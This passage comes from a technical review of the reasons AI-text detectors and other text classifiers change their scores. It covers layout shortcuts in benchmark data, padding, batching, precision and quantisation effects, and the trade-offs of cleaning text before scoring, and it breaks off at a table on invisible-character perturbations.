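| CHEAT computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

On the three sets of arXiv abstracts, the formatting measurements separate the classes almost perfectly, and removing them lowers the probe's score by 0.20 to 0.27. On the other seven sets, removing them lowers it by at most 0.027. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, the human and machine abstracts have almost no difference in formatting but differ in average word length, and the word-based classifier separates them almost without error. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard this as a real difference in style that a detector may legitimately use.

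They also compare the probe with the winners of the two competitions, who reached an accuracy of 0.975 at SemEval and a macro-F1 of 0.831 at COLING. That comparison is weak because the probe was trained and tested on abstracts from the same set, whereas the winners had to classify texts from sources that were not in the training data. These included student essays at SemEval and a mixture of essays, peer reviews and other texts at COLING. On the English part of the COLING competition, the accuracy of the organisers' own RoBERTa classifier fell from 96.2% on development texts from the same sources as the training data to 74.9% on the test texts. Newer models and unfamiliar types of text may explain most of that fall, so it doesn't measure the effect of the formatting shortcut.

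The fairer comparison is with the three detectors that Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran on the same sets: the encoder DeBERTa-v3, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. None scored above 0.868 on the arXiv abstracts.

### Changing only the layout

The probe shows that the data contain a shortcut, but a detector might not use it. To test whether it does, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written texts the layout of human ones and recorded the effect on its scores. They call the altered texts format counterfactuals and make each one in four steps.

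1. They measure the layout of the human texts and of the machine texts in each set: the distribution of line lengths, how often a double space follows a sentence, and the rates of curly quotation marks and long dashes.
2. They strip the text's own formatting, as in the table above.
3. They impose one of the two measured layouts. The program breaks lines at lengths drawn from the measured distribution and adds double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes at the measured rates.
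4. They delete everything except letters and digits from the original and the altered text and check that the two remainders are identical.

The last step reduces the sample sentence "The café's first refund wasn't paid." to "Thecafésfirstrefundwasntpaid", whatever its line breaks and apostrophes look like. Replacing "refund" with "payment" would make the text fail the check. The check would miss two words run together or "3.5" changed to "35". The stripping and imposing steps aren't designed to make such changes, so this matters more to anyone reusing the check with other alterations.

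A detector's decisions might also be unstable under any change of layout. Each machine-written text therefore gets a placebo as well, a version with the layout of the machine texts. If T is the number of machine-written texts that the detector flags in their original form, H the number of these that it stops flagging in the human layout, and P the number that it stops flagging in the machine layout, the reliance score is

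reliance = (H − P) / T

A value of 0 means that the human layout reverses no more decisions than the placebo. The score counts only texts that the detector originally flagged, so it can exaggerate the effect for a weak detector. The few texts that such a detector flags may be the ones whose layout looked most machine-like, and a new layout is most likely to reverse those decisions.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore treat a different measure as the main one. It covers all machine-written texts and needs no threshold. With s(x) for the score of the original text, s(x_H) for its score in the human layout and s(x_M) for its score in the machine layout, it is

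mean score change = mean of [s(x) − s(x_H)] − mean of [s(x) − s(x_M)]

The original score cancels, so this equals the mean of s(x_M) − s(x_H), which is how much more machine-like the detector scores the same words in the machine layout than in the human one.

### Results for three public detectors

Voznyuk and Grabovoy applied the test to three publicly downloadable detectors, none of them trained on the ten sets. OpenAI published the oldest in 2019 to recognise the output of its GPT-2 model. Another belongs to HC3, a collection of answers by human experts and ChatGPT introduced in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023). The newest, *RADAR* (2023), was trained against a paraphrasing program. Current detectors may behave differently.

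The table shows results for six of the ten sets, each with 500 machine-written texts. "Reversed" is the reliance score as a percentage, and "score" is the mean score change.

| Set | HC3: reversed | HC3: score | GPT-2 detector: reversed | GPT-2 detector: score | RADAR: reversed | RADAR: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval arXiv | 45.3% | +0.200 | 34.3% | +0.137 | 17.7% | −0.006 |
| M4 arXiv | 57.9% | +0.267 | 23.0% | +0.121 | 5.4% | −0.019 |
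| COLING arXiv | 42.3% | +0.207 | 34.7% | +0.138 | 11.5% | +0.013 |
| M4 peer reviews | 31.2% | +0.097 | 0.3% | +0.002 | 0.0% | −0.002 |
| IDMGSP | −33.9% | −0.171 | −0.5% | −0.005 | 3.5% | +0.046 |
| CHEAT | −1.6% | −0.010 | 0.4% | 0.000 | 0.0% | +0.001 |

The HC3 detector depends most on layout. It originally flagged only 183 of the 500 machine-written M4 abstracts, and the human layout reversed 106 of these decisions, net of the placebo. On the SemEval abstracts, about 20 of RADAR's 113 correct decisions changed, net of the placebo, although its mean score hardly moved and Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that it doesn't rely on formatting. The mean could have stayed nearly constant if the scores of the flagged texts fell while those of other texts rose. An operator would still notice the changed decisions.

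The study's abstract gives the share of a detector's correct decisions that re-wrapping reverses as 20–27%, but the main text gives 42–58%. The abstract seems to have mislabelled the HC3 detector's mean score change, which is +0.20 to +0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. That mean covers all 500 texts, including the many that the detector had already missed, and a text with a score of 0.05 can lose no more than 0.05. The 42–58% counts only decisions that were correct at first and is the figure to use for reversed decisions.

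The formatting difference is reversed in IDMGSP, where 24% of the machine-written introductions contain line breaks and none of the human ones do. The HC3 detector's reliance score is negative on this set, but it should be positive if it only reflected which texts the detector happened to flag. The machine layout reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions and the human layout only 7.9%. On CHEAT, whose two classes have the same formatting, the score was close to zero. These two results make the effect hard to explain as general instability.

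The effect also went in one direction. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave human texts the machine layout, no detector changed more than 2% of its correct decisions. The three detectors treat wrapped lines as a sign of a human writer, but don't treat unwrapped lines as a sign of a machine. On these texts, a PDF export that adds line breaks would therefore make the detectors miss machine texts, not falsely flag human ones. The detectors may have learned this from a similar difference in their own training texts, but the study didn't examine those texts.

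A quick run of the surface probe predicted this behaviour fairly well. Across the ten sets, the probe's macro-F1 and the HC3 detector's reliance had a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means that both rank the sets in the same order. This is only a rough indication, because there were just ten sets and six came from one family. The probe did not predict how badly a detector trained on one set would do on the others.

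### The role of the tokeniser

Whether a classifier can learn this shortcut depends on its tokeniser. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 on each set. RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps line breaks and double spaces, while DeBERTa-v3's discards both. The table shows each model's macro-F1 on held-out texts from the set it was trained on.

| Set | Surface probe | RoBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
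| M4 arXiv | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval arXiv | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING arXiv | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa did at least as well as the probe. DeBERTa-v3 did about as well as the probe on stripped text, which fits the explanation that it can't detect the line breaks. A leaderboard built on these abstracts would rank RoBERTa far ahead for a reason unrelated to recognising machine writing.

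The missing line breaks probably don't explain the whole gap. The classifier that used only words reached 0.880 to 0.917 on the same sets, so the text contained useful signals that DeBERTa-v3 missed. In the original *M4* experiments, a version of XLM-RoBERTa classified the arXiv test abstracts without error, although its tokeniser also turns line breaks into spaces. That test was easier because ChatGPT was the only machine writer. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained their encoders for three passes through the data and acknowledge that a larger or better-tuned model might have scored higher.

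RoBERTa's high scores did not carry over to other data. After training on any of the arXiv sets, it had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on each of four benchmarks that Voznyuk and Grabovoy describe as format-clean. This score results from putting every text into one class. If half the texts are human and the classifier calls everything machine-written, its F1 score is 0.667 for the machine class and 0 for the human class, which average to 0.333. RoBERTa presumably called every text machine-written because it found no wrapped lines, which it had learned to associate with human writers.

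### Removing the cue before training

One remedy is to strip the formatting before training, so that the classifier can't learn from line breaks. Voznyuk and Grabovoy did this for all ten sets, then trained on each set and tested on the other nine, after removing near-duplicates of the training texts from the test data.

When RoBERTa was tested on texts from the same dataset it was trained on, stripping the formatting lowered its macro-F1 from 0.981 to 0.907, averaged over the ten datasets. The drop was 0.225 on the arXiv datasets. When it was tested on the other datasets, its macro-F1 rose from 0.662 to 0.692. The gap between the two scores shrank by a third, from 0.320 to 0.216, but about 70% of that came from the lower score on its own dataset and only 30% from the higher score on the others. The lost points came from a shortcut, so an operator gives up little.

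The gain is much larger where the shortcut had done the most damage. For the RoBERTa models trained on arXiv abstracts and tested on the four format-clean benchmarks, the mean rose from 0.333 to 0.652:

- trained on COLING abstracts: up by 0.411
- trained on SemEval abstracts: up by 0.347
- trained on M4 abstracts: up by 0.197

A macro-F1 of 0.652 is still poor, since random guessing would score about 0.5, and the model trained on M4 abstracts reached only about 0.53. Stripping removed the shortcut, but training on these abstracts still didn't prepare the model well to detect machine writing in other collections. Results barely changed for sets without a strong formatting difference, such as CHEAT (0.958 before and 0.964 after). DeBERTa-v3 stayed at 0.878 on the collection it was trained on and went from 0.649 to 0.651 on others, as expected from a tokeniser that already discards whitespace.

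A more elaborate remedy failed. It keeps the formatting but gives each training text a weight:

weight = 1 − p

Here p is the probability that the surface probe assigns to the correct class. A text with p = 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and a text with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.5, so the encoder should learn mainly from texts whose formatting doesn't reveal the class. On the arXiv sets, however, the probe's confidence was about 99% for nearly every text, so hardly any text kept a useful weight. On the SemEval abstracts, both encoders ended up assigning every text to one class.

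Averaged over all sets, RoBERTa's macro-F1 with weighting was 0.836 on the set it was trained on and 0.657 on the others, both worse than with stripping alone. Weighting helped slightly where the probe was informative but not certain. For example, with training on IDMGSP, the score on other sets rose from 0.669 to 0.684. The method therefore suits data with a partial shortcut, but the shortcut in the arXiv abstracts is almost total.

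### How far the findings reach

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested only English scientific texts, and they altered whitespace and punctuation but not lists, headings or bold type. Other data may be less affected. They report that the makers of RAID, a large benchmark for AI-text detectors, also found formatting differences, such as numbered lists in machine-written recipes, but estimated that these had little effect on detection.

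Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond line breaks. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) analysed a detector's errors and found that highly structured machine-written texts could mislead it. The study concludes that the detector had learned features specific to the machine texts in its training data rather than features of machine writing in general.

Classifiers can also confuse source with author in Russian texts. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) collected 1,882 documents, with human texts from archives and machine texts from four language models. A classifier given only the source of each document separated the two classes perfectly in the median of thirteen test splits. Kirichenko also removed the emphasis markers from one text without changing its words. The preparation software then divided headings from running text differently, and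 every model that could score the text switched its classification from machine to human.

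## When the same characters still score differently: padding, batching and precision

Extra line breaks can change the score of a classifier that relies on them, but a score can also change when every character stays the same. Suppose an operator scores a typed complaint on a quiet evening and gets 0.49, then scores the same complaint pasted from a PDF, with extra line breaks, on a busy morning and gets 0.51. The line breaks may explain the difference, but the server probably also processed the two versions alongside different numbers of other texts, which can change a score. The operator can attribute the difference to the line breaks only after scoring both versions under identical conditions.

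Kasa and colleagues, who work at Amazon, measured these conditions one at a time. They trained 180 classifiers: four designs in three sizes, each on five public datasets of film reviews, news and emotional messages, with three random seeds. The designs were:

- a BERT encoder with a classification layer
- a BERT model that fills in a hidden label word
- a GPT-2 model that predicts the label as the next token after the text
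- a GPT-2 model that calculates how probable the whole text is under each label and picks the label with the highest result (the whole-text design below)

A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless, so the study included only the 158 models whose accuracy was at least 15% above random guessing in relative terms. The reference run scored one text at a time on a graphics processor (GPU), in full precision and with padding to a fixed length. Each comparison changed one of these settings.

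In the formula p = N(E(P(x))), padding can change the output of P, and so the model's input. Batch size (the number of texts processed together), number format and hardware change only E, the arithmetic on an unchanged input. Padding therefore puts even texts with a clear top class at risk. When the two highest logits were at least 4 apart, which for two classes means a score above 0.98, changes in arithmetic flipped none of 3.65 million decisions, while padding flipped 51 of 46,006 with two classes and 312 of 74,745 with more.

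### How padding shifts a text

A GPU processes a batch of texts as a table with one row per text. Padding fills the shorter rows, and a mask makes the model ignore it. BERT's padding goes on the right, but models that continue a text usually need it on the left because they predict the next token from the last column.

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the vector of the token there. If the software takes the position from the column number in the batch, a text of L tokens left-padded to width T gets positions T − L to T − 1. The table shows what happens to a 12-token complaint.

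| Width of the table | Padding tokens before the complaint | Positions by column | Positions by order of real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (scored alone) | 0 | 0–11 | 0–11 |
| 20 | 8 | 8–19 | 0–11 |
| 39 | 27 | 27–38 | 0–11 |
| 128 | 116 | 116–127 | 0–11 |

The mask hides the padding but can't undo the shift, which is already part of the real tokens' vectors. The user wangkuiyi described an example on the forum of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, they reported that GPT-2 continued a sentence about a dog sensibly, but repeated one word after four masked padding tokens were added on the left. The reply recommended keeping each word's position the same regardless of the padding.

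In tests by Kasa and colleagues, switching between padding texts to a fixed width and padding them to the width of the longest text in the batch changed the label in 35,591 of 176,778 comparisons (20.1%) with GPT-2 models. It changed none in the same number of comparisons with BERT models. The average flip rate across all 158 models was 10.3%, the largest effect of any single setting. That average depends heavily on the mix of models, since more than half had no flips and a tenth had flip rates above 40%. The switch changed 40.0% of labels for published GPT-2 models that the researchers trained further, a higher rate than for GPT-2 models trained from scratch.

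The effect requires both left padding and a learned vector for each column. BERT also learns a vector for each position, but it pads on the right, so its text always starts in the same column. Qwen3 pads on the left but uses rotary positions, which rotate each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the shift cancels out if padding moves the tokens from positions 8 and 10 to 27 and 29. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, pads on the right and uses rotary positions. Neither Qwen3 nor ModernBERT changed a label in 29,463 comparisons.

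The fix is to number only the real tokens, starting from 0, as in the last column of the table. GPT-2 models trained and run with this rule changed no labels in 25,986 comparisons. When the researchers put the column positions back, 5,769 labels changed, so the test could detect the fault. The average accuracy of the models using the rule was within about a third of a percentage point of that of the models using column positions throughout.

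Applying the fix only after training is risky because the model then receives positions it hasn't learned to use, which lowered accuracy by up to 9.88 points. Among fifteen published GPT-2 models corrected this way, only one of 29,463 labels changed with the padding, but five of the models had begun to give every text the same label. Checking only the flip rate would have missed this failure.

For GPT-2, padding on the right leaves token positions unchanged, and Hugging Face's documentation for the model recommends it. The 20.1% therefore comes from a set-up the documentation advises against, though text-generation software may well use it.

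Padding that isn't fully masked can also affect models that use rotary positions. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found that small amounts of it shift the internal representations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Another mistake is to average the padding vectors into the classifier's result, which changed 28 of 64 GPT-2 labels in a small test by Kasa and colleagues.

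### How formatting changes the padding

Artefacts make texts longer, so they can widen a batch. Suppose the 12-token complaint shares a left-padded batch with a 20-token message, which puts the complaint at positions 8 to 19. If the message comes from a PDF with 19 extra line breaks, and each becomes a token, the batch is 39 tokens wide and the complaint moves to positions 27 to 38, which may change its score even though its own text is the same.

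A fixed width prevents this, but positions still shift when the text's own length changes. With a width of 128, a text of 100 tokens occupies positions 28 to 127. If an email import adds eight line breaks, the text occupies positions 20 to 127, so the first word moves from 28 to 20. Removing the line breaks restores the old score, but that doesn't show that the line breaks themselves changed it, because removing them also moves the words back. If positions are counted from the first real token, the first word is at position 0 in both versions.

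Padding effects may also depend on traffic. Large batches nearly always contain a long text, so their width varies less. For one set of GPT-2 models, the share of labels that differed between fixed and variable width fell from 9.9% with 8 texts per batch to 1.6% with 256. Each figure comes from 192 comparisons.

### Batch size and number format

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds to 100, whereas 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library for running neural networks, therefore warns that a CPU and a GPU can give different results for the same input.

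*LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server groups the requests that happen to arrive together, and the way the GPU splits up a sum depends on the size of the group. The additions for the same text can therefore happen in a different order at different times of day.

How much batch size matters depends on the number format. In full precision, with 32 bits per number, Kasa and colleagues found that batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. Operators often use 16-bit formats instead because they are faster and need less memory. In the most extreme case, changing the batch size in one of these formats, bf16, moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. Across all formats tested, batch size changed 0.02% of labels on average and 5.2% in the worst comparison.

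The other common 16-bit format, fp16, keeps ten binary digits of each number's fraction, while bf16 keeps seven and uses the rest for a wider range. Switching from full precision to bf16 changed 2 of 192 labels for the whole-text GPT-2 design, and switching to fp16 changed none. None of the BERT encoder's labels changed in either format, and its logits moved by at most 0.028 in bf16. With two classes, that could change a score by up to about 0.014. The line break in the spaCy example changed the score by 0.009, and a change that small is weak evidence of a formatting effect unless both versions ran in the same way.

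The whole-text design is more sensitive to numerical drift because it adds up a log-probability for every token. If each token's value can drift by up to ε, the gap between two classes can drift by up to 2Lε for a text of L tokens, compared with 2ε for a classifier that uses a single output. With ε = 0.001 and 300 tokens, the limit is 0.6 for the whole-text design and 0.002 for the single-output classifier. In a bf16 test on 256 film reviews, the largest change in a logit rose from 0.41 to 1.53 as text length grew from 32 to 256 tokens. Likelihood-based detectors that average the per-token values keep the drift in the average within ε.

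*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports similar results for larger published models. The study tested probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally for a text. The probes classified film reviews and text messages using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In full precision, changing the batch size between 4, 8 and 16 altered none of 201,960 decisions. Across all changes in batch size and format, 0.076% of decisions changed when the probe read the end of the input. All texts were padded to the same width, so the experiment did not test the effect of padding.

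Decisions were less stable when the probes were applied to text that the model was generating. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of decisions changed between the two runs. The rate was 12.9% where the runs had produced different tokens and 0.15% where the tokens matched. Rounding had changed which of two almost equally likely words the model chose, and that affected the rest of the text, as the extra spaces did in Hardy's education plans.

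### Quantisation and a change of device

Quantisation stores a model's numbers as small integers to save memory and time. The software divides each number by a scale and rounds the result, then multiplies by the scale when it needs the number again. With 8-bit integers, the scale is often the largest absolute value divided by 127. If the largest value is 12.7, the scale is 0.1 and 0.50 stays 0.50. If the largest value is 38.1, the scale is 0.3 and 0.50 becomes 0.60.

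Some systems calculate the quantisation scale from the whole batch while the model runs. The content of one user's text then affects another's score, even if the batch's size and width stay the same. Kasa and colleagues found that, with this method, replacing the other texts in the batch changed 2.1% of labels for the whole-text GPT-2 design in batches of 8 and 3.6% in batches of 256. BERT labels hardly changed. Without quantisation, replacing the other texts left the outputs identical to the last bit.

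Moving models from the GPU to a CPU without quantising them changed no labels in 128 comparisons for each family. But operators often move a classifier to a CPU and quantise it at the same time, to run it more cheaply. Doing both changed about 0.3% of labels for the BERT encoder, about 2% for the two middle designs and 5.6% for the whole-text GPT-2 design, where the figure for the worst model was 39%.

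Stronger compression changes more decisions, often without a visible loss of accuracy. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's replies so that a system can choose the better one. They reduced the weights to 4 bits and compared the models' choices before and after on 2,985 pairs of replies. In one model with about a billion parameters, 119 choices changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy moved only from 88.41% to 88.38%. Models with 0.6 billion parameters changed 6.8% to 12.3% of their choices, and those with 8 billion changed 1.1% to 1.6%, depending on the compression method.

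Shewale and colleagues estimate the chance of a changed choice from the original margin m, here the difference between the two replies' scores, and the standard deviation σ of the changes that compression causes in it:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to σ gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin of 2σ gives 2.3%. The formula overestimated the flip rate in all 30 combinations of reward model and compression method, usually by 20% to 45%, so it gives a cautious first estimate. It can underestimate the rate for judges that answer in words. In one case it predicted 23.6% and the measured rate was 37.6%. It also covers only choices between two replies, so it doesn't apply to decisions at a fixed threshold, which a uniform drift in scores can change.

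### What the fixes cost

| Cause | Fix | Result in the tests by Kasa and colleagues | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding shifts positions | Number only real tokens, in training and in use | No labels changed in 25,986 comparisons | None in speed: 2.0 to 2.5 times as many texts per second, because batches need less padding |
| Batch size changes the order of additions | Use routines that always add in the same order | Identical logits for all 64 texts tested | 1.3 to 1.5 times the processing time for large batches |
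| Neighbouring texts change the integer scale | Fix the scale before deployment | Identical logits whatever the neighbours | A calibration run on sample texts |
| Rounding flips near-ties | Score small-margin texts again, alone and in full precision | Found all 44 changed labels among 1,274 texts | 22.45% of texts scored twice |

Each fix addresses only the cause it targets. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted routines that add numbers in a fixed order. Such routines wouldn't correct token positions that shift with the padding.

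Rescoring has to target the texts whose scores are close to the point where the system's decision changes. For a system with a threshold of 0.8, Kasa and colleagues rescored only the texts with scores near 0.8, 4% of the total, and found 18 of the 21 changed decisions.

### Limits of the measurements

The 180 models started from random weights, and the smallest had a single layer. The later checks on published models covered one GPT-2 model, ModernBERT and a small Qwen3, so they can't show how large the effects are in a current guard model. The tasks were also fairly easy and most texts had wide margins, so rounding could cause more changes in a moderation filter with many texts near its threshold.

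The percentages are averages over planned combinations of settings, not estimates of how often labels change in live traffic. The tests used one type of GPU, one type of CPU and two phones, and left out the specialised programs that many companies use to serve models. Kasa and colleagues also kept the wording and layout of every text fixed, so the claim that added line breaks shift positions is inferred from the mechanism, and the size of the effect in real PDFs and emails is unmeasured.

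## Cleaning text before it is scored

Fixed token positions and full precision make a model's scores repeatable, but a pasted text can still contain different characters from a typed one. Cleaning can remove these differences before the tokeniser runs, and it works with any classifier because it doesn't change the model. But every cleaning step can also delete something the author meant to write.

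A pipeline for text from several channels can have seven steps:

1. Decode the bytes in the right encoding, and repair text that an earlier program decoded wrongly.
2. Extract the words from HTML, PDF, Markdown or email. This includes removing tags, converting codes such as `&eacute;`, deleting the > before quoted lines and rejoining words that a line break has split.
3. Apply Unicode normalisation, and replace ligatures and full-width letters with ordinary ones.
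4. Remove invisible characters.
5. Fold look-alikes, which means replacing a letter from another alphabet with the one it resembles.
6. Replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones.
7. Collapse whitespace, so that each run of spaces, tabs and line breaks becomes one space.

### What cleaning should achieve

Let C be the whole pipeline and f a reformatting, such as wrapping lines or curling apostrophes. The operator lists the reformattings that the channels are known to cause, and the pipeline should satisfy

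C(f(x)) = C(x)

for every text x and every f on the list. The tokeniser then receives the same string for both versions, so under identical running conditions the scores are identical too. For these reformattings, the flip rate is zero without any retraining.

The table applies the seven steps to the versions of the sample sentence from the section on channels. The target is the typed version, "The café's first refund wasn't paid."

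| Version | Steps that change it | Same as the typed version afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Word processor | quotation marks | yes |
| Copy from a PDF | extraction, ligatures, quotation marks | yes |
| HTML source | extraction | yes |
| Markdown source | extraction | yes |
| U+202F in place of a space | whitespace | yes |
| Quoted email | extraction, whitespace | yes |
| File read in the wrong encoding | decoding | yes |
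| Scan | none | no: `The cafe's flrst refundwasn't paid.` |

The seven steps leave the scan unchanged because it contains only ordinary letters and spaces, and "cafe" is a correct English spelling. Repairing it requires information about words, which none of the steps uses.

The Unicode Consortium guarantees that applying NFC normalisation a second time changes nothing, but a pipeline that combines NFC with other steps may not be stable in this way. Suppose a pipeline applies NFC and then replaces look-alike letters, and OCR has read the é in "café" as a Cyrillic е followed by a combining accent. Unicode has no single code point for this pair, so NFC leaves it unchanged. The look-alike step then replaces the Cyrillic letter with a Latin e, still followed by the accent. If the pipeline runs again, NFC combines the two into é. A company that cleans its texts on arrival and again before scoring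 would therefore get a different string from a company that cleans them once.

Satisfying the equation also isn't enough to make a pipeline good, because a program that deletes every character satisfies it. Texts that differ in meaning must remain different after cleaning, which limits how far each step can go.

### Why the order matters

Encoding repair has to run before NFKC. Otherwise, NFKC turns the ™ in a garbled apostrophe (â€™) into the letters TM, and a repair program can't recover the original bytes.

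Collapsing whitespace too early causes similar damage. In UTF-8, à consists of the bytes C3 and A0. Windows-1252 assigns A0 to the no-break space, so decoding à as Windows-1252 produces Ã followed by a no-break space. Once a program replaces this with an ordinary space, the two bytes no longer form a letter. Because ordinary spaces are so common, ftfy, an open-source library for repairing text, restores the A0 only where the evidence is strong. According to ftfy's *“Fixer” functions*, the library also keeps the control characters U+0080 to U+009F, which are clues to how the text was damaged.

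Whether to straighten quotation marks before or after repairing wrongly decoded text depends on the text. Suppose a program turns "café's" into "cafÃ©'s" and a word processor then curls the apostrophe. In Windows-1252, the curly apostrophe is byte 92, which is invalid on its own in UTF-8, so the whole string can't be decoded consistently until the apostrophe is straightened. ftfy includes an example of this kind. An em dash needs the repair first. Its UTF-8 bytes are E2 80 94, and byte 94 is a closing curly quotation mark in Windows-1252. If the pipeline straightens that mark before the repair, the dash is lost.

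Repeating the sequence can solve both cases. The first pass repairs the dash and then straightens the apostrophe, which allows the second pass to repair the é. ftfy repeats its list of fixes until the text stops changing. The order of the fixes still matters, because the text can stop changing while it is still wrong.

The extraction step uses line breaks, so it has to run before the last step, which collapses whitespace. In "re-⏎fund", the line break shows that the hyphen probably comes from typesetting. After collapsing, the text reads "re- fund", which resembles the correct phrase "pre- and post-sale". The > signs in a quoted email are easy to recognise at the start of a line, but in the middle of a collapsed text they could mean "greater than".

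NFC normalisation combines an accent with its letter only when the two are next to each other. If a zero-width space separates them, NFC leaves them uncombined, and they stay that way when the space is later removed. The pipeline therefore needs to normalise after removing invisible characters, even if it has already normalised once. The same applies after replacing look-alikes, as the Cyrillic example shows.

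Folding look-alikes and applying NFKC can also convert the same character differently. A blog post by the developer paultendo, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, compares NFKC with the Unicode Consortium's list of look-alikes. The long s (ſ) of old printing resembles an f, so the list maps it to f, while NFKC maps it to s. Folding first turns "teſt" into "teft", whereas applying NFKC first gives "test". The list also maps a bold mathematical 1 to the letter l, while NFKC maps it to the digit 1. Applying NFKC first avoids all 31 conflicts because it replaces these characters before the look-alike step.

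### What each step can destroy

Encoding repair relies on guesswork, so it can wrongly alter a support ticket that quotes garbled text on purpose. When a channel is known to always send UTF-8, a program can decode its text without guessing. For other channels, ftfy has a cautious setting that repairs a text only if one consistent sequence of decoding steps explains all of it.

Tag removal is safe only for HTML. In a typed message that says "balance <10 and refund >5", a simple tag remover would delete everything from < to >. Converting codes can also damage typed text, since some programs would turn "this&not that" into "this¬ that". ftfy converts only codes that end in a semicolon, and by default it converts none if the text contains a <. The HTML version of the sample sentence contains tags, so ftfy would leave `&eacute;` as it is unless the operator runs an HTML parser first. Rejoining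 split words can also change the meaning, as when "re-⏎sign" (sign again) becomes "resign".

**Unicode normalisation.** NFKC turns 2² into 22, and it turns 1½ into 11⁄2 because it rewrites ½ as 1, a fraction slash and 2. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ recommends NFC for general text and describes NFKC and NFKD as most suitable for restricted domains such as identifiers. In version 4.0, ftfy changed its default from NFKC to NFC and added separate fixes for ligatures and character widths, which make some of NFKC's less harmful changes. This combination handles the ligature in the sample sentence and leaves exponents alone. The width fix alters the spacing of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, but operators can switch it off. The tokeniser will still alter exponents and fractions if it applies NFKC itself, as XGLM's does.

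Some languages need invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium's standard on security mechanisms gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and "names" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without the same character, and the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner (U+200D). Some emoji also need joiners. The emoji for a woman working at a computer consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and removing the joiner leaves two separate emoji.

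The standard lists the contexts in which a system should allow these two characters. The non-joiner is allowed between two letters that would otherwise connect, and both characters are allowed after a virama, a sign that suppresses a consonant's built-in vowel in Indic scripts. These rules are for identifiers such as domain names, so a filter for running text would need an exception for emoji. ftfy doesn't remove joiners. It removes the byte order mark, but its documented list of removals doesn't include the zero-width space (U+200B), so operators need their own rule to remove it.

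Folding, which replaces look-alike characters with their Latin equivalents, damages text that is properly written in another alphabet. The Russian word for a refund, возврат, has three letters that resemble Latin ones (о, р and а). A program that replaced them would produce a word in two alphabets, which a tokeniser would break into rare pieces. An operator with Russian-speaking customers could restrict folding to words that already mix alphabets. The Unicode Consortium designed its look-alike procedure for comparing two strings, not for producing text to display. It maps the digit 1 to the letter l, for example, so "Flat 11" would become "Flat ll". Its results can also change between versions of Unicode, whereas normalisation is stable for all characters that both versions define.

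**Quotation marks and dashes.** Replacing an em dash with a hyphen turns "the refund—late again" into "the refund-late again", so a hyphen with a space on each side is safer. Either replacement also removes a possible cue for AI-text detectors. ftfy straightens quotation marks but leaves dashes unchanged.

**Whitespace.** In the programming language Python, indentation determines which commands belong together:

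```
if paid:
    close()
    notify()
```

Collapsing all whitespace to single spaces can change what a text means. Two programs that differ only in whether `notify()` is indented under `if paid:` both become `if paid: close() notify()`, although the unindented version sends the notification even when nobody has paid. In a table with tabs between its columns, "Refunds", an empty cell and "12" become "Refunds 12", as if the 12 had been in the second column. Keeping blank lines and collapsing only single line breaks would preserve paragraphs, but PDF extraction can add extra blank lines. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a wrapped line in those languages should join the next one without a space.

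How much information cleaning removes depends on the text, so one fixed pipeline is unlikely to suit every channel. Collapsing whitespace loses little in the English comments that a moderation filter scores, but it loses a lot in the spreadsheets and code that a document router receives.

### Nine detectors on altered human texts

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how much harm uncleaned characters do and how much of it cleaning can undo. Most tests of AI-text detectors, including the one by Devalla and colleagues, alter only the machine-written texts, but Shill and Nandi also altered the human texts in the same way.

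Shill and Nandi took 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written texts from each of two public English collections, RAID and DetectRL. They tested nine detectors: seven likelihood-based ones, including three versions of Fast-DetectGPT with different reference models, and two trained classifiers, RADAR and the HC3 detector. For each detector, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on half of the unaltered human texts, to give a false-positive rate of 1%. On the other half, the detectors flagged an average of 1.1% of texts in RAID and 0.9% in DetectRL, so the thresholds worked as intended. They then applied the same thresholds to all the altered texts.

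At the threshold, Binoculars flagged 6 of 720 unaltered human texts in RAID and 531 of 720 machine-written ones. After invisible characters were added, it flagged 886 of the 1,440 human texts. The table shows the results for all nine detectors, with RAID in the last three columns.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, invisible characters: RAID | Human texts flagged, invisible characters: DetectRL | Machine texts detected: unaltered | Machine texts detected: invisible characters | Machine texts detected: extra spaces |
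|---|---|---|---|---|---|
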